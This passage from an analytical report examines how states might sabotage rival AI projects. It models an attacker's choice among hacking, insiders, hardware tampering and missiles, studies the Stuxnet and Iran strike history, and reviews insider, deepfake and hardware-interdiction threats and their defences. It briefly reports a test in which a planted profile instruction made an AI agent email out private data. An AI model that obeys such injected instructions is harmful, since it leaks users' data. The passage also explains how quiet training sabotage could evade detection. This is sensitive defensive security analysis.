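| Missile | 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 200 |

If stopping the rival is worth 100 to an attacker, hacking is worth 0.5 × 100 − 5 − 0.3 × 20 = 39, far more than any other channel. If the project then hardens its software and cuts the hackers' chance of success from 0.5 to 0.1, hacking is worth −1, and the attacker switches to using an insider, which is worth 13. If the project also screens its staff better and cuts the insider's chance of success to 0.1, every channel has a negative value and the attacker gives up.

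For an attacker who values stopping the rival at 300, the same two measures lead to a missile:

| Channel | *V* = 100, no hardening | *V* = 100, network hardened | *V* = 100, network and insiders hardened | *V* = 300, no hardening | *V* = 300, network hardened | *V* = 300, network and insiders hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 39 | −1 | −1 | 139 | 19 | 19 |
| Insider | 13 | 13 | −12 | 83 | 83 | 8 |
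| Hardware | −1 | −1 | −1 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Proxy | −3 | −3 | −3 | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| Missile | −120 | −120 | −120 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **Choice** | Network | Insider | Nothing | Network | Insider | Missile |

The missile is worth 60 to this attacker both before and after hardening. The attacker switches to it because hardening removes the two better options. The project also ends up worse off, because the attacker's chance of stopping it rises from 50% to 90%.

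The stakes therefore decide whether hardening leads to abandonment or escalation. The model gives two thresholds for *V*, one below which the attacker does nothing and one above which it fires a missile:

| What the project has hardened | Attacker does nothing if *V* is below | Attacker fires a missile if *V* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 | 498 |
| Network | 63 | 342 |
| Network and insiders | 103 | 298 |

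Each round of hardening leads more of the less committed attackers to give up and more of the highly committed ones to use open force. Those in between keep using covert channels. With both the network and the staff hardened, any attacker with a *V* between 103 and 298 would tamper with hardware. A missile is worth firing only if *V* is above about 233, so if the project closed every other channel completely, an attacker with a lower *V* would give up.

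On these numbers, the dangerous case is a state that believes a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. A state that only wants to slow a competitor would probably give up or settle for a less effective covert method. That same state could become dangerous as the rival's project advanced, even if the project's security didn't change.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats stopping the rival as a single goal that every channel serves equally well. In practice, a hacker can steal secrets while preparing to do damage, an insider can spoil the work unnoticed, and a missile can destroy buildings but collects no information. Morgan and Palmer found that a model in which states pursue several goals fitted data on alliances, military spending and who starts conflicts better than a model in which states pursue only security. A state that hacks an AI project mainly to learn how far it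 has got could not learn this by bombing it.

The channels also affect one another. Suppose recruiters depend on hackers to find the right engineer, so hardening the network cuts the insider's chance of success from 0.35 to 0.2. The attacker with a *V* of 100 then gives up after the first round of hardening, because using the insider is worth −2.

Skills and habit also affect whether a state switches. A state without spies in the rival's country would need years to build a network, so its cost for the insider channel would be much higher than the 10 in the table. The hackers, the spies and the air force also have separate budgets and commanders, and a cyber unit that loses access will probably ask for more money to get it back. Only a head of government could order a strike on a nuclear-armed rival, and that person would weigh much more than the loss of cyber access. Habits like these would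 keep a state hacking for longer than the model predicts.

Finally, the attacker has to guess every number in the formula. It may overestimate a project's defences and give up on a channel that would have worked, which is how diffusion of benefits comes about. It may also misjudge the retaliation. In the example with a *V* of 300, the missile scores 60 and hardware tampering 59, but if retaliation would cost 202 instead of 200, tampering would be the better choice. No government can predict a rival's response to within 1%, so when two channels are this close, the decision could depend on which adviser's estimate the leader believes.

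## Iran's enrichment programme: from malware to bombs

Foreign governments have attacked Iran's nuclear programme for almost twenty years, using malware, recruited agents, assassinations, explosives and air strikes. They often used several of these methods at once. The malware came early and the heaviest bombing came last, an order that fits the displacement argument, but there is no public evidence that the attackers turned to bombs because Iran had secured its computers.

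Enrichment increases the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations need a few percent, and bombs need about 90%. Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at very high speed. Its main enrichment plants were at Natanz and Fordow, which lies deep inside a mountain. A complex at Isfahan produced the gas. Iran has always denied wanting a bomb.

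### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malware that the United States and Israel used to break centrifuges at Natanz. The computers controlling the centrifuges had no connection to the internet, a precaution called an air gap, so someone had to carry the malware inside. *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019) reported that the Dutch intelligence service AIVD supplied that person after the CIA and Israel's Mossad asked for help in 2004.

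The recruit was an Iranian engineer who posed as a mechanic. According to NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019), the AIVD set up a front company to get into Natanz, but the Iranians were suspicious of it, and only a second company succeeded. The engineer visited several times and collected information about the control computers, which the Americans and Israelis used to adapt the malware. Around September 2007 he brought the malware in on a USB stick.

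Modderkolk's later investigation pointed to a different man. Cyber Daily's *Dutch engineer revealed as Stuxnet agent* (2024) identifies him as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer who worked in Dubai. In both accounts, the man who carried the malware was working with Dutch intelligence and had access to the site.

An early version of Stuxnet closed valves in six of the 18 groups of centrifuges in one part of the plant, while the monitoring system showed operators that nothing was wrong. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) suggests that this could have damaged many centrifuges while destroying too few to make the operators suspicious.

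The clearest sign of damage was the later loss of centrifuges at Natanz. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the plant had 8,692 in November 2009 and that Iran had withdrawn about 1,000 of them by February 2010. These machines often broke anyway, but Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, judged that Iran had lost more than normal wear would explain.

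Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's programme vary widely. The Jerusalem Post's *Secret Dutch mole aided Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuke program* cites analysts who put the losses at about 2,000 centrifuges and the delay at up to a couple of years. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) puts the delay at under three months. The lower figure is more plausible, because Iran kept accumulating enriched uranium throughout. An analysis quoted by Iran Times concluded that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the growth of its stockpile.

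Assigning blame for Stuxnet took years. Security researchers found the malware in the summer of 2010, and in 2012 reporters revealed the covert American campaign behind it, which Morton refers to by its code name, Olympic Games. Iran admitted some damage in late 2010, replaced the broken machines and continued enrichment.

Slayton estimated that the operation probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, mainly because of the intelligence they needed. Details such as how Iranian engineers controlled centrifuge pressure were not generally stored on computers, so the attackers needed spies on the ground. Even so, she thought both sides valued the nuclear programme at far more than they spent on attacking or defending it. A determined state might therefore pay for such an operation again.

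### Killings and explosions

Attackers killed four Iranian nuclear scientists between January 2010 and January 2012. The first killing came several months before researchers found Stuxnet. Iran usually blamed Israel and the United States within a day. It later named the Natanz plant after one of the dead, Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan. In November 2020 attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments regarded as the head of Iran's past weapons work. Iran blamed Israel the same day, and within a week its parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20%.

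It is hard to tell how much these killings slowed the work. Stricker and Dubowitz, in *Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress*, describe a programme that expanded from the late 1990s until June 2025, during both sabotage and diplomacy. The dead scientists may have mattered more to weapon design than to enrichment, but outsiders have much less to measure in weapon design.

Saboteurs also attacked Natanz itself. An explosion and fire in July 2020 destroyed about three-quarters of a new plant for assembling centrifuges, according to The Intercept (2021). In April 2021 another blast cut the site's power. Iranian officials first reported no harm and later acknowledged damage to centrifuges. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, thought the saboteurs had wanted to destroy the centrifuges, because power is easy to restore.

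Iran responded by making the programme harder to attack and more dangerous. After the 2020 fire, it announced that it would build a replacement hall inside a mountain near Natanz. After the 2021 blast, it blamed Israel within a day, and a day later announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. The sabotage may have delayed the programme, but it also gave Iran a reason, or at least an excuse, to start producing the material that has since worried its enemies most.

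### The strikes of June 2025

By 2025 US intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months, but did not think it had decided to. The Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes* points out that Iran had been this close for more than a year, and calls the situation an urgent risk but not an imminent threat. The United States and Iran held talks from April to June, in which Iran refused to give up enrichment, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). On June 12 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, found Iran in breach of its obligations.

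Israel attacked within hours, bombing nuclear sites and killing scientists. The Washington Free Beacon's *'This Time the Israeli Effort Is Different'* puts the number of scientists killed at 19. But Israel had no bombs that could reach a site as deep as Fordow, as CSIS's *Damage to Iran’s Nuclear Program* explains. On June 22 American bombers struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

The strikes did far more damage than Stuxnet had. Albright's institute estimated that they knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, all that Iran had installed at its three enrichment sites, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). But they added only roughly six months to the time US intelligence thought Iran would need for a bomb, bringing its estimate to between nine months and a year, according to the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited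 new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*. The delay was this short because Iran probably still had its enriched uranium.

Israel and the United States both announced their attacks, so nobody had to investigate who was responsible. Iran fired missiles at Israel that killed 31 people and shut down the Haifa oil refinery, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The U.S.-Israeli Joint War on Iran*. It also attacked an American air base in Qatar. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, saying that inspectors would pass secrets to the countries that had bombed it, the Jerusalem Post reports.

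### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, while negotiations were still under way (Davenport, 2026, *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step*). This time they concentrated on Iran's leadership, armed forces and arms industry, and did little new damage to enrichment at the nuclear sites. Israel also bombed places where it believed Iranians were working on the weapon itself. Iran Watch's *Iran War* (2026) mentions a compound near Tehran where Israel says scientists had moved this work after the 2025 strikes.

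Experts disagree about the effect. In May, US intelligence estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb, the same as before the war. Albright's institute thought Iran was unlikely to complete a weapon even in one to two years, because it had lost equipment and experienced people. The institute counted between nine and 12 weapons-related sites among the targets (Vilches Arguello, 2026, *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*). Satellite images can show that a building is gone, but not whether its staff and equipment had already left, so the institute's estimate is less certain than the US one on that point. US intelligence could still have underestimated the loss of expertise.

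Iran retaliated on a much larger scale than in 2025. It fired missiles and drones at Israel and the Gulf states, hitting data centers among other targets in the Gulf. It also choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. Despite a truce in April and a preliminary deal in June, fighting resumed in July.

The strikes have also left outsiders knowing less about the programme. The IAEA had planned to inspect a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 13, 2025, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported in November that the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council in October that he had seen no sign of repairs at the bombed sites, according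 to the Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). But he could not verify what had happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

### Did better software security cause the switch?

Hardening does not seem to have pushed the attackers from malware to bombs, because the killings began while Stuxnet was still secret. According to an account reposted by Law in Action, the attackers used Stuxnet instead of an air strike to avoid attribution and escalation, so they were already choosing between hacking and bombing before Iran had any reason to improve its defences against Stuxnet.

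The discovery of Stuxnet may still have pushed some sabotage from malware to explosives. Once researchers had published their analysis of the malware, Iran could look for it and take more care over contractors and USB sticks. But the first Natanz explosion came in 2020, ten years after the discovery, and nobody has shown that Iran's computers had become too secure for American or Israeli hackers.

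The problem with malware was different, because the programme had grown. The 1,000 centrifuges lost around the end of 2009 were more than a tenth of those at Natanz, but by June 2025 the same number would have been less than a twentieth of Iran's total. Hackers who were just as good at breaking in could therefore have achieved much less.

Burying the programme does not explain a switch to bombs either, because rock protects against bombs much better than against malware. Burying it did make Israel more dependent on American help, and may have encouraged the attackers to strike before Iran had moved more of the work underground.

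Urgency and failed diplomacy explain more. Israel and the United States believed that Iran was within months of a bomb and would not give up enrichment. Yet Iran had already been that close for more than a year, and in both 2025 and 2026 the attackers struck while diplomacy was still going on. They may have been wrong to give up on it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* argues that poor technical understanding on the American side probably contributed to President Trump's belief that the talks in early 2026 were making no progress.

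The biggest change by June 2025 was that Iran was less able to hit back. Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran had armed partly to deter an attack on Iran, and had bombed Iran's air defences in October 2024. This fits Lindsay's 2013 conclusion from Stuxnet that cyber options are most attractive when deterrence is intact. A state that fears retaliation has a reason to prefer malware, and that reason weakens as the fear does.

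The earlier model of an attacker's choice gives the same result. If the loss from retaliation for a missile fell from 200 to 20, the less committed attacker would value the missile at 60 and hacking at 39, so it would choose the missile even though the network was as easy to enter as before.

The Stuxnet operation also suggests that attackers can combine channels rather than try the next one only when the last has failed. A recruited person supplied the information that made the malware work and, by both Dutch accounts, carried the malware across the air gap. Better screening of contractors might have stopped the cyberattack without any improvement in the software.

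### How an AI project differs

The United States and Israel could bomb Iran without fearing nuclear retaliation. An American strike on a Chinese AI project, or a Chinese strike on an American one, would carry that risk. Iran also lost part of its ability to retaliate, which is unlikely to happen to the United States or China. Iran's history is therefore a poor guide to whether one superpower would bomb another's data centers, though it may better indicate what would happen to an AI project in a weaker country.

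Iran's programme was also slow enough for attackers to spend years on a single operation. About three years passed between the request to the Dutch and the delivery of the malware. At the rate Epoch AI estimates, the computing power of the largest AI data center would grow about 35-fold in that time. After three years of preparation, a saboteur would probably find that the project had replaced the target, and a rival in a hurry might skip such slow methods.

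Most AI data centers would be easier to bomb than Fordow because they are above ground. But there are many more of them, and a project could move some of its work to another site. An AI project might also be easier to damage by hacking than a centrifuge plant, since much of its work is software. Hackers would need the kind of specialist knowledge Slayton describes mainly to attack the cooling or power.

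Iran also seems to have kept its most valuable product, uranium enriched to 60%, through two bombing campaigns. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* cites an estimate that more than 260 kilograms of it may be buried at Isfahan. An AI project could protect a finished model far more easily by copying it, but would still need working chips to run the model or train the next one.

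## Recruited insiders and impersonation

In both Dutch accounts of Stuxnet, the malware entered Natanz with a man who had permission to be there. Frontier AI projects give similar permission to thousands of employees and contractors, so a state whose hackers can no longer get in could use an insider instead. It could recruit or coerce an employee, plant its own agent through the hiring process, or trick someone who means no harm.

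### Recruited, coerced and planted insiders

Saudi Arabia recruited help inside Twitter. Straight Arrow News' *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia* reports that a jury found that Ahmad Abouammo, who managed the company's media partnerships in the Middle East, took bribes to pass users' private information to Saudi officials. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* names a second employee whom prosecutors accused of doing the same.

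Criminals recruit much more openly. In 2021 the ransomware gang LockBit changed the wallpaper on its victims' computers to an advertisement promising millions of dollars to insiders at other companies. In 2025 someone from another gang, Medusa, offered the BBC's cyber correspondent, Joe Tidy, a quarter of the ransom if he let the gang into the BBC through his laptop.

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support agents to copy customer records. The records covered fewer than 1% of its monthly users, but the criminals used them to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over money. They also demanded $20 million from Coinbase to keep quiet. Coinbase refused, and estimated that the incident would cost it between $180 million and $400 million.

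Support agents earn little, and these agents only had to copy records they could already see. The engineers who run training at an AI company earn much more, and some researchers earn millions of dollars a year, so a bribe would have to be very large to tempt someone who cared only about money. But AI projects also depend on technicians and contractors who earn ordinary wages, and a state can appeal to loyalty or resentment as well as greed.

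Coercion works on people who would refuse a bribe. In 2004 a gang in Belfast held the families of two Northern Bank employees hostage until the men helped it steal £26.5 million from the vaults. A state can use less violent methods, such as threatening an employee's relatives who still live in the country. In its stock-market filing of November 2026, Anthropic told investors that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure its staff (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

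Planting insiders is usually hard, but North Korea has done it on a large scale. Its IT workers apply for remote jobs under false or stolen identities, mainly to earn foreign currency for the government. Christina Chapman, an American, kept dozens of company laptops running in her Arizona home so that employers would think the workers were in the United States. The scheme placed workers at 309 American companies and earned more than $17 million. In 2025, a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. Later that year, Amazon said it had blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024.

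Some of these applicants change their faces on video. In 2025 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested how hard this was. A researcher with no experience of manipulating images took just over an hour, on a five-year-old computer, to build a false face that worked in live video. In 2024 the security-training company KnowBe4 hired a North Korean after four video interviews and a background check. He had used a stolen American identity and an AI-altered photograph. KnowBe4 caught him only because he began loading malware as soon as his work laptop arrived.

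Frontier AI projects face such applicants too. Anthropic states in its filing that it has been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". But a saboteur newly hired as a remote contractor would need months or years to earn access to an important training run, and one who did the job well enough to be promoted would meanwhile be helping the project they were sent to sabotage.

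### Why sabotage is harder than theft

A thief only needs to read the right files once, but a saboteur needs write access, meaning permission to change code, data or settings, which usually far fewer people have. The change also has to get past colleagues and automatic tests, and then remain in place long enough to do harm. A thief can resign the next day, whereas a saboteur may have to stay while the organization investigates what went wrong.

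Sabotage does have one advantage over theft. Companies look for thieves by watching for large or unusual data transfers, which a saboteur doesn't need to make.

Sabotage by an insider is easy to mistake for an accidental failure. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and traced most of them to faulty hardware. One or two more crashes would hardly stand out, but they would also do little damage, because engineers restart the run from a recent saved copy.

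Quiet degradation could do more harm. Suppose that identical training runs would differ in their final scores by chance, with a standard deviation of *σ*, and that a saboteur lowers the expected score by *d*. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a project would need roughly

*n* = 16(*σ*/*d*)²

clean runs and the same number of suspect ones. If the damage is as large as the normal variation, so that *d* = *σ*, that means 16 of each. No project could afford to repeat its largest training run 32 times.

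But the noise hides only slight damage. If the damage were four times the normal variation, one run of each kind would be enough to reveal it. Developers also predict a large model's performance before they train it. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. A run that did much worse than forecast would lead to an investigation. A saboteur could avoid this by slightly damaging many runs, or by spoiling the small experiments that a project uses to decide what to build next. Either would take longer and give colleagues more chances to notice.

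The same noise is a problem for whoever pays the saboteur. A state that bribes an engineer to steal a file can check the file, but if it bribes one to spoil a training run and the model turns out badly, it can't easily tell whether the engineer caused the failure. The engineer could take the money, do nothing and claim credit for the next ordinary failure. A state would therefore want someone loyal or frightened, and such people are harder to find than people who want money.

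### Insider cases at AI companies

Linwei Ding's case is the best documented. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* reports that between May 2022 and April 2023, while a software engineer at Google, he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about the company's AI technology from its systems and uploaded them to a personal account. During this time he was negotiating to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own company, as China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) describes.

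In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that in August the judge upheld the theft convictions but acquitted him of espionage, because there was too little evidence that Ding had meant to work with the Chinese government. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding is appealing. The best-known insider at an AI company may therefore have been working only for himself, and he damaged nothing. But he copied confidential files for almost a year, which suggests that someone with a state's help and better discipline could have done much more.

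The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes a more recent case, still before the courts, against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer OpenAI hired in July 2025. On about September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an encrypted recorder hidden in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room. Cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room several times, though he was not authorized to attend meetings there. Investigators later found dozens of recordings, some with AI-written transcripts, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

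It is unclear whether anyone sent him. Prosecutors allege that he was in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought his wife and infant son business-class tickets home, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. His lawyer says prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). The judge who granted him bail in November said "there is no spy story that we're talking about right now", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prosecutors have asked the court to revoke the bail. The alleged conduct is eavesdropping, which would not itself disrupt a training run.

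The only public case of an insider damaging AI training occurred at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In October 2024 the company said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's training runs. It called rumours of losses in the tens of millions of dollars exaggerated, but sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. Chinese media attributed his actions to a grievance over computing resources. No state appears to have been involved. If ByteDance's account is right, one intern could disrupt a research team at a leading company, although the company caught him within months and the interference did not affect its commercial models.

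None of these cases suggests that states have turned to insiders because software became too hard to hack. Ding began copying files in 2022, long before AI could find many software flaws. No state is publicly known to have recruited someone to sabotage an AI project, though a successful case would probably stay secret.

AI companies are preparing for insider recruitment. Constantin, summarising a Financial Times investigation, writes that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and fenced off parts of its offices, that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies to watch its own staff, and that Meta keeps other employees out of the building where its most advanced AI team works. Companies have also begun teaching staff about "honeypots", in which an agent starts a romance with a target to get information, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026).

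### Deceived insiders

An attacker who can impersonate a colleague doesn't have to recruit an insider. In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. He suspected fraud until he joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people). He then made 15 transfers worth about $25 million.

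Attackers often impersonate staff to the help desk because its job is to let people back into their accounts. In April 2025 hackers broke into the British retailer Marks and Spencer after posing as someone who worked with the company and reportedly persuading help-desk staff to reset a password. As far as anyone has reported, they needed a convincing story and some personal details but did not need AI. The company stopped taking online orders for about six weeks and expected to lose around £300 million in profit.

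In the summer of 2025, someone posing as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails in an AI imitation of his voice for at least two of them. A group that the security company Proofpoint links to China posed as an Anthropic employee and a former White House official to try to steal the logins of AI policy experts (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*).

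A saboteur gains most by deceiving someone who can make or approve changes. An attacker who tricks an engineer and takes over their account might get the same write access as a recruited engineer. The attack is then a network intrusion, and the project can use its network defences against it.

### How well people detect fakes

People are bad at recognising cloned voices. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, played listeners pairs of short recordings and asked whether both came from the same person. When one was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners said they were the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, listeners correctly identified clones only about 60% of the time.

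Listeners did somewhat better in *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (Mai et al., 2023), which used older software. The 529 participants detected fake speech 73% of the time in both English and Mandarin, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. People in both experiments knew that some voices might be fake, so they were probably more suspicious than an employee taking a call from the boss.

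AI can also write the emails. Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent phishing messages, which try to trick people into clicking a harmful link, to 101 volunteers. They compared generic messages with personalised ones:

| Who wrote the message | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing message | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with human corrections | 56% |

AI-written messages easily beat generic ones in the experiment. Each group had about 25 people, so each of the higher figures could be off by 20 percentage points, which is too imprecise to show that AI is exactly as good as an expert. The AI also researched the recipients itself, which removes most of the hours of work that used to limit this sort of attack.

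Training staff to be more careful seems to do very little. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. Trained employees failed only 1.7% less often than untrained ones.

### Harder software or cheaper deception?

If hardening were pushing attackers from software towards people, a smaller share of intrusions should exploit software flaws and a larger share should depend on human error or deception. The opposite seems to have happened, at least until 2025. The telecoms company Verizon studies thousands of breaches each year, and in its 2025 report about 60% involved a human element, such as a successful trick or a mistake, roughly the same as the year before. Attackers got in through a software flaw in 20% of breaches, about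 a third more than a year earlier. The report covers breaches from before AI models became very good at finding flaws, but AI has since sped up attacks on ordinary organisations' software, so a reversal is unlikely.

The better explanation for deepfakes and AI-written phishing is that AI has made deception easier, not that hardened software has pushed attackers elsewhere. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, reports that hackers in early 2025 mostly used AI to save work, for example by writing phishing messages in several languages. They had not given up on attacking software, since they also used AI to look for flaws and write malware.

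Login security is an exception. For years a stolen password was often all an attacker needed. Then companies began asking for a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, and attackers started calling help desks to get it reset. They were after the same accounts by a different method, which criminologists call displacement. This suggests that a state locked out of an AI company's software would try deceiving the company's staff before attempting anything riskier.

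### Defences and their costs

The most effective defences against deception work even when nobody spots the fake. A hardware login key is a small device that proves the user's identity only to the genuine website, so a fake site can't use what it collects. In 2022 a phishing campaign fooled three employees of the internet company Cloudflare into typing their passwords into a fake login page, but the attackers couldn't get in because Cloudflare required hardware keys. The same campaign succeeded against Twilio, a communications company. Hardware keys don't help, however, if a caller who sounds upset can persuade the help desk to register a new one.

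A call-back rule covers that gap. The employee hangs up and calls the supposed colleague on a number already in the company's directory. The rule would probably have saved Arup $25 million, because a single call to the real chief financial officer would have exposed the fraud. Each call takes a few minutes, and the rule requires managers not to punish junior staff for doubting them.

Two-person approval means that nobody can make an important change alone. It works against every kind of insider, including one who is being blackmailed, and it matters most when few people have access. Suppose each person with write access has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a saboteur in a given year:

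| People with write access | Chance of at least one saboteur | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 50 | 5% | 0.1% |

The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, but the pattern holds for any small number. Cutting access from 1,000 people to 50 makes a lone saboteur about 13 times less likely and a pair more than 200 times less likely. Real recruits are not independent, since a state that has recruited one engineer may ask for an introduction to another. Approvers also get tired, and one saboteur is enough if the second person approves everything without reading it.

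Vetting means checking people's identities, finances and connections before they get access. Gekker and colleagues list vetting adapted to sensitive AI work as one area where companies and governments need to cooperate. A company can check references, but only a government knows whether an applicant has met a foreign intelligence officer. Vetting would work better against impostors than against employees whom a state recruits or threatens years after they are hired.

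All of this slows research. Engineers at AI companies are used to reading one another's code and trying things out quickly. The tighter controls on employees' access that researchers call for in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) would require them to give up some of that. A project with strict compartments may also miss mistakes that someone outside the team would have caught.

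Foreign-born staff bear much of the burden. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI talent, found that 38% of the top AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. A project that turned such people away would lose far more than most saboteurs could destroy. Suspicion alone can drive them away. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to failed prosecutions of academics. Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 American scientists of Chinese descent and reported in 2023 that 61% said they had thought about leaving the country.

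Screening by nationality would also miss many recruited insiders. A state can bribe or blackmail citizens of any country, and Abouammo, whom Saudi officials bribed while he worked at Twitter, was American. Rules that apply to everyone with write access are fairer and probably work better.

### Whether AI closes this channel too

AI can read every change to a project's code, which no human reviewer has time to do. It also doesn't have to guess the author's motives, because a model that finds accidental flaws should find many planted ones as well. The project can fix the flaw first and decide later whether to suspect anyone. This makes automated review of changes the most promising of the insider defences, and it improves as the models do. It is weak against sabotage that is not a flaw in the code, such as a poor choice of training data that the engineer can defend as a reasonable judgement.

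Using AI to watch people is less promising, because saboteurs are rare. In a project with 5,000 staff and one saboteur, a monitoring system might catch the saboteur 99% of the time and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else each month. It would then flag about 50 innocent people every month for each guilty one. Investigators would soon stop taking the alerts seriously, or damage morale by investigating them.

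Monitoring is more useful once there is something to investigate. At OpenAI, staff found the recorder by looking behind a television. Prosecutors then cited Alfozan's earlier questions to a workplace tool about meeting rooms and calendars, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). The case also shows how such tools can help insiders, who no longer have to risk seeming odd by asking a colleague. More generally, Mandiant found that companies often have old mistakes in their file permissions. These did little harm while nobody could find the files, but AI search tools let employees find the files and sometimes change them.

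AI might also reduce the number of people who need access. If AI agents did most of the engineering, a project could limit write access to a few dozen people, which would bring the benefits in the table above. But each of those people would control far more of the work, so a state would know whom to pursue and would gain more if it succeeded.

Agents can also be deceived. In one test, Mandiant staff planted an instruction in a user's profile that made an AI agent email them private data every time the user logged in. An agent with write access that followed such instructions would be as useful to a saboteur as a gullible engineer, and might make the same mistake in many places at once. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked rules on what AI agents may do third among priorities in AI security. A project that replaced staff with agents before it had such rules could become easier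 to sabotage.

AI will probably make it harder for an insider to sabotage a well-run project through its code, though more slowly than it hardens the software, because companies also have to change how people work. It will do much less to prevent sabotage by the electricians, cleaners and technicians who work around the machines. Some of them can reach the chips and cables without touching any code, so reviewing software changes would not reveal what they did.

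## Tampering with hardware before it arrives

Factory workers, hauliers, customs officers and resellers can all handle a data center's equipment before the project's technicians do. A state that tampers with the equipment through one of them needs neither a software flaw nor a recruit inside the project.

Hardware interdiction means seizing, altering or replacing equipment on its way from maker to user. It differs from design-stage sabotage, in which someone at the chip designer or the factory builds in a flaw that every buyer may receive. Export controls deny a rival equipment openly, so the rival knows what it lacks. A hidden tracker lets its owner see where a shipment has gone, but it leaves the equipment working and can't spoil a training run. People use the word "backdoor" loosely for several of these methods, despite their differences.

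### Who can reach the equipment

| Equipment | Who handles it before delivery | What a state could gain |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Mostly American designers and Taiwanese factories, then distributors and resellers | Wrong results, early failures or a way to switch the chips off |
| Servers | Assemblers, many of them Taiwanese, and their parts suppliers | Control of a machine at a level its software can't see |
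| Network equipment | Mostly American brands, with many optical parts from China | Copies of the traffic, or broken links between chips |
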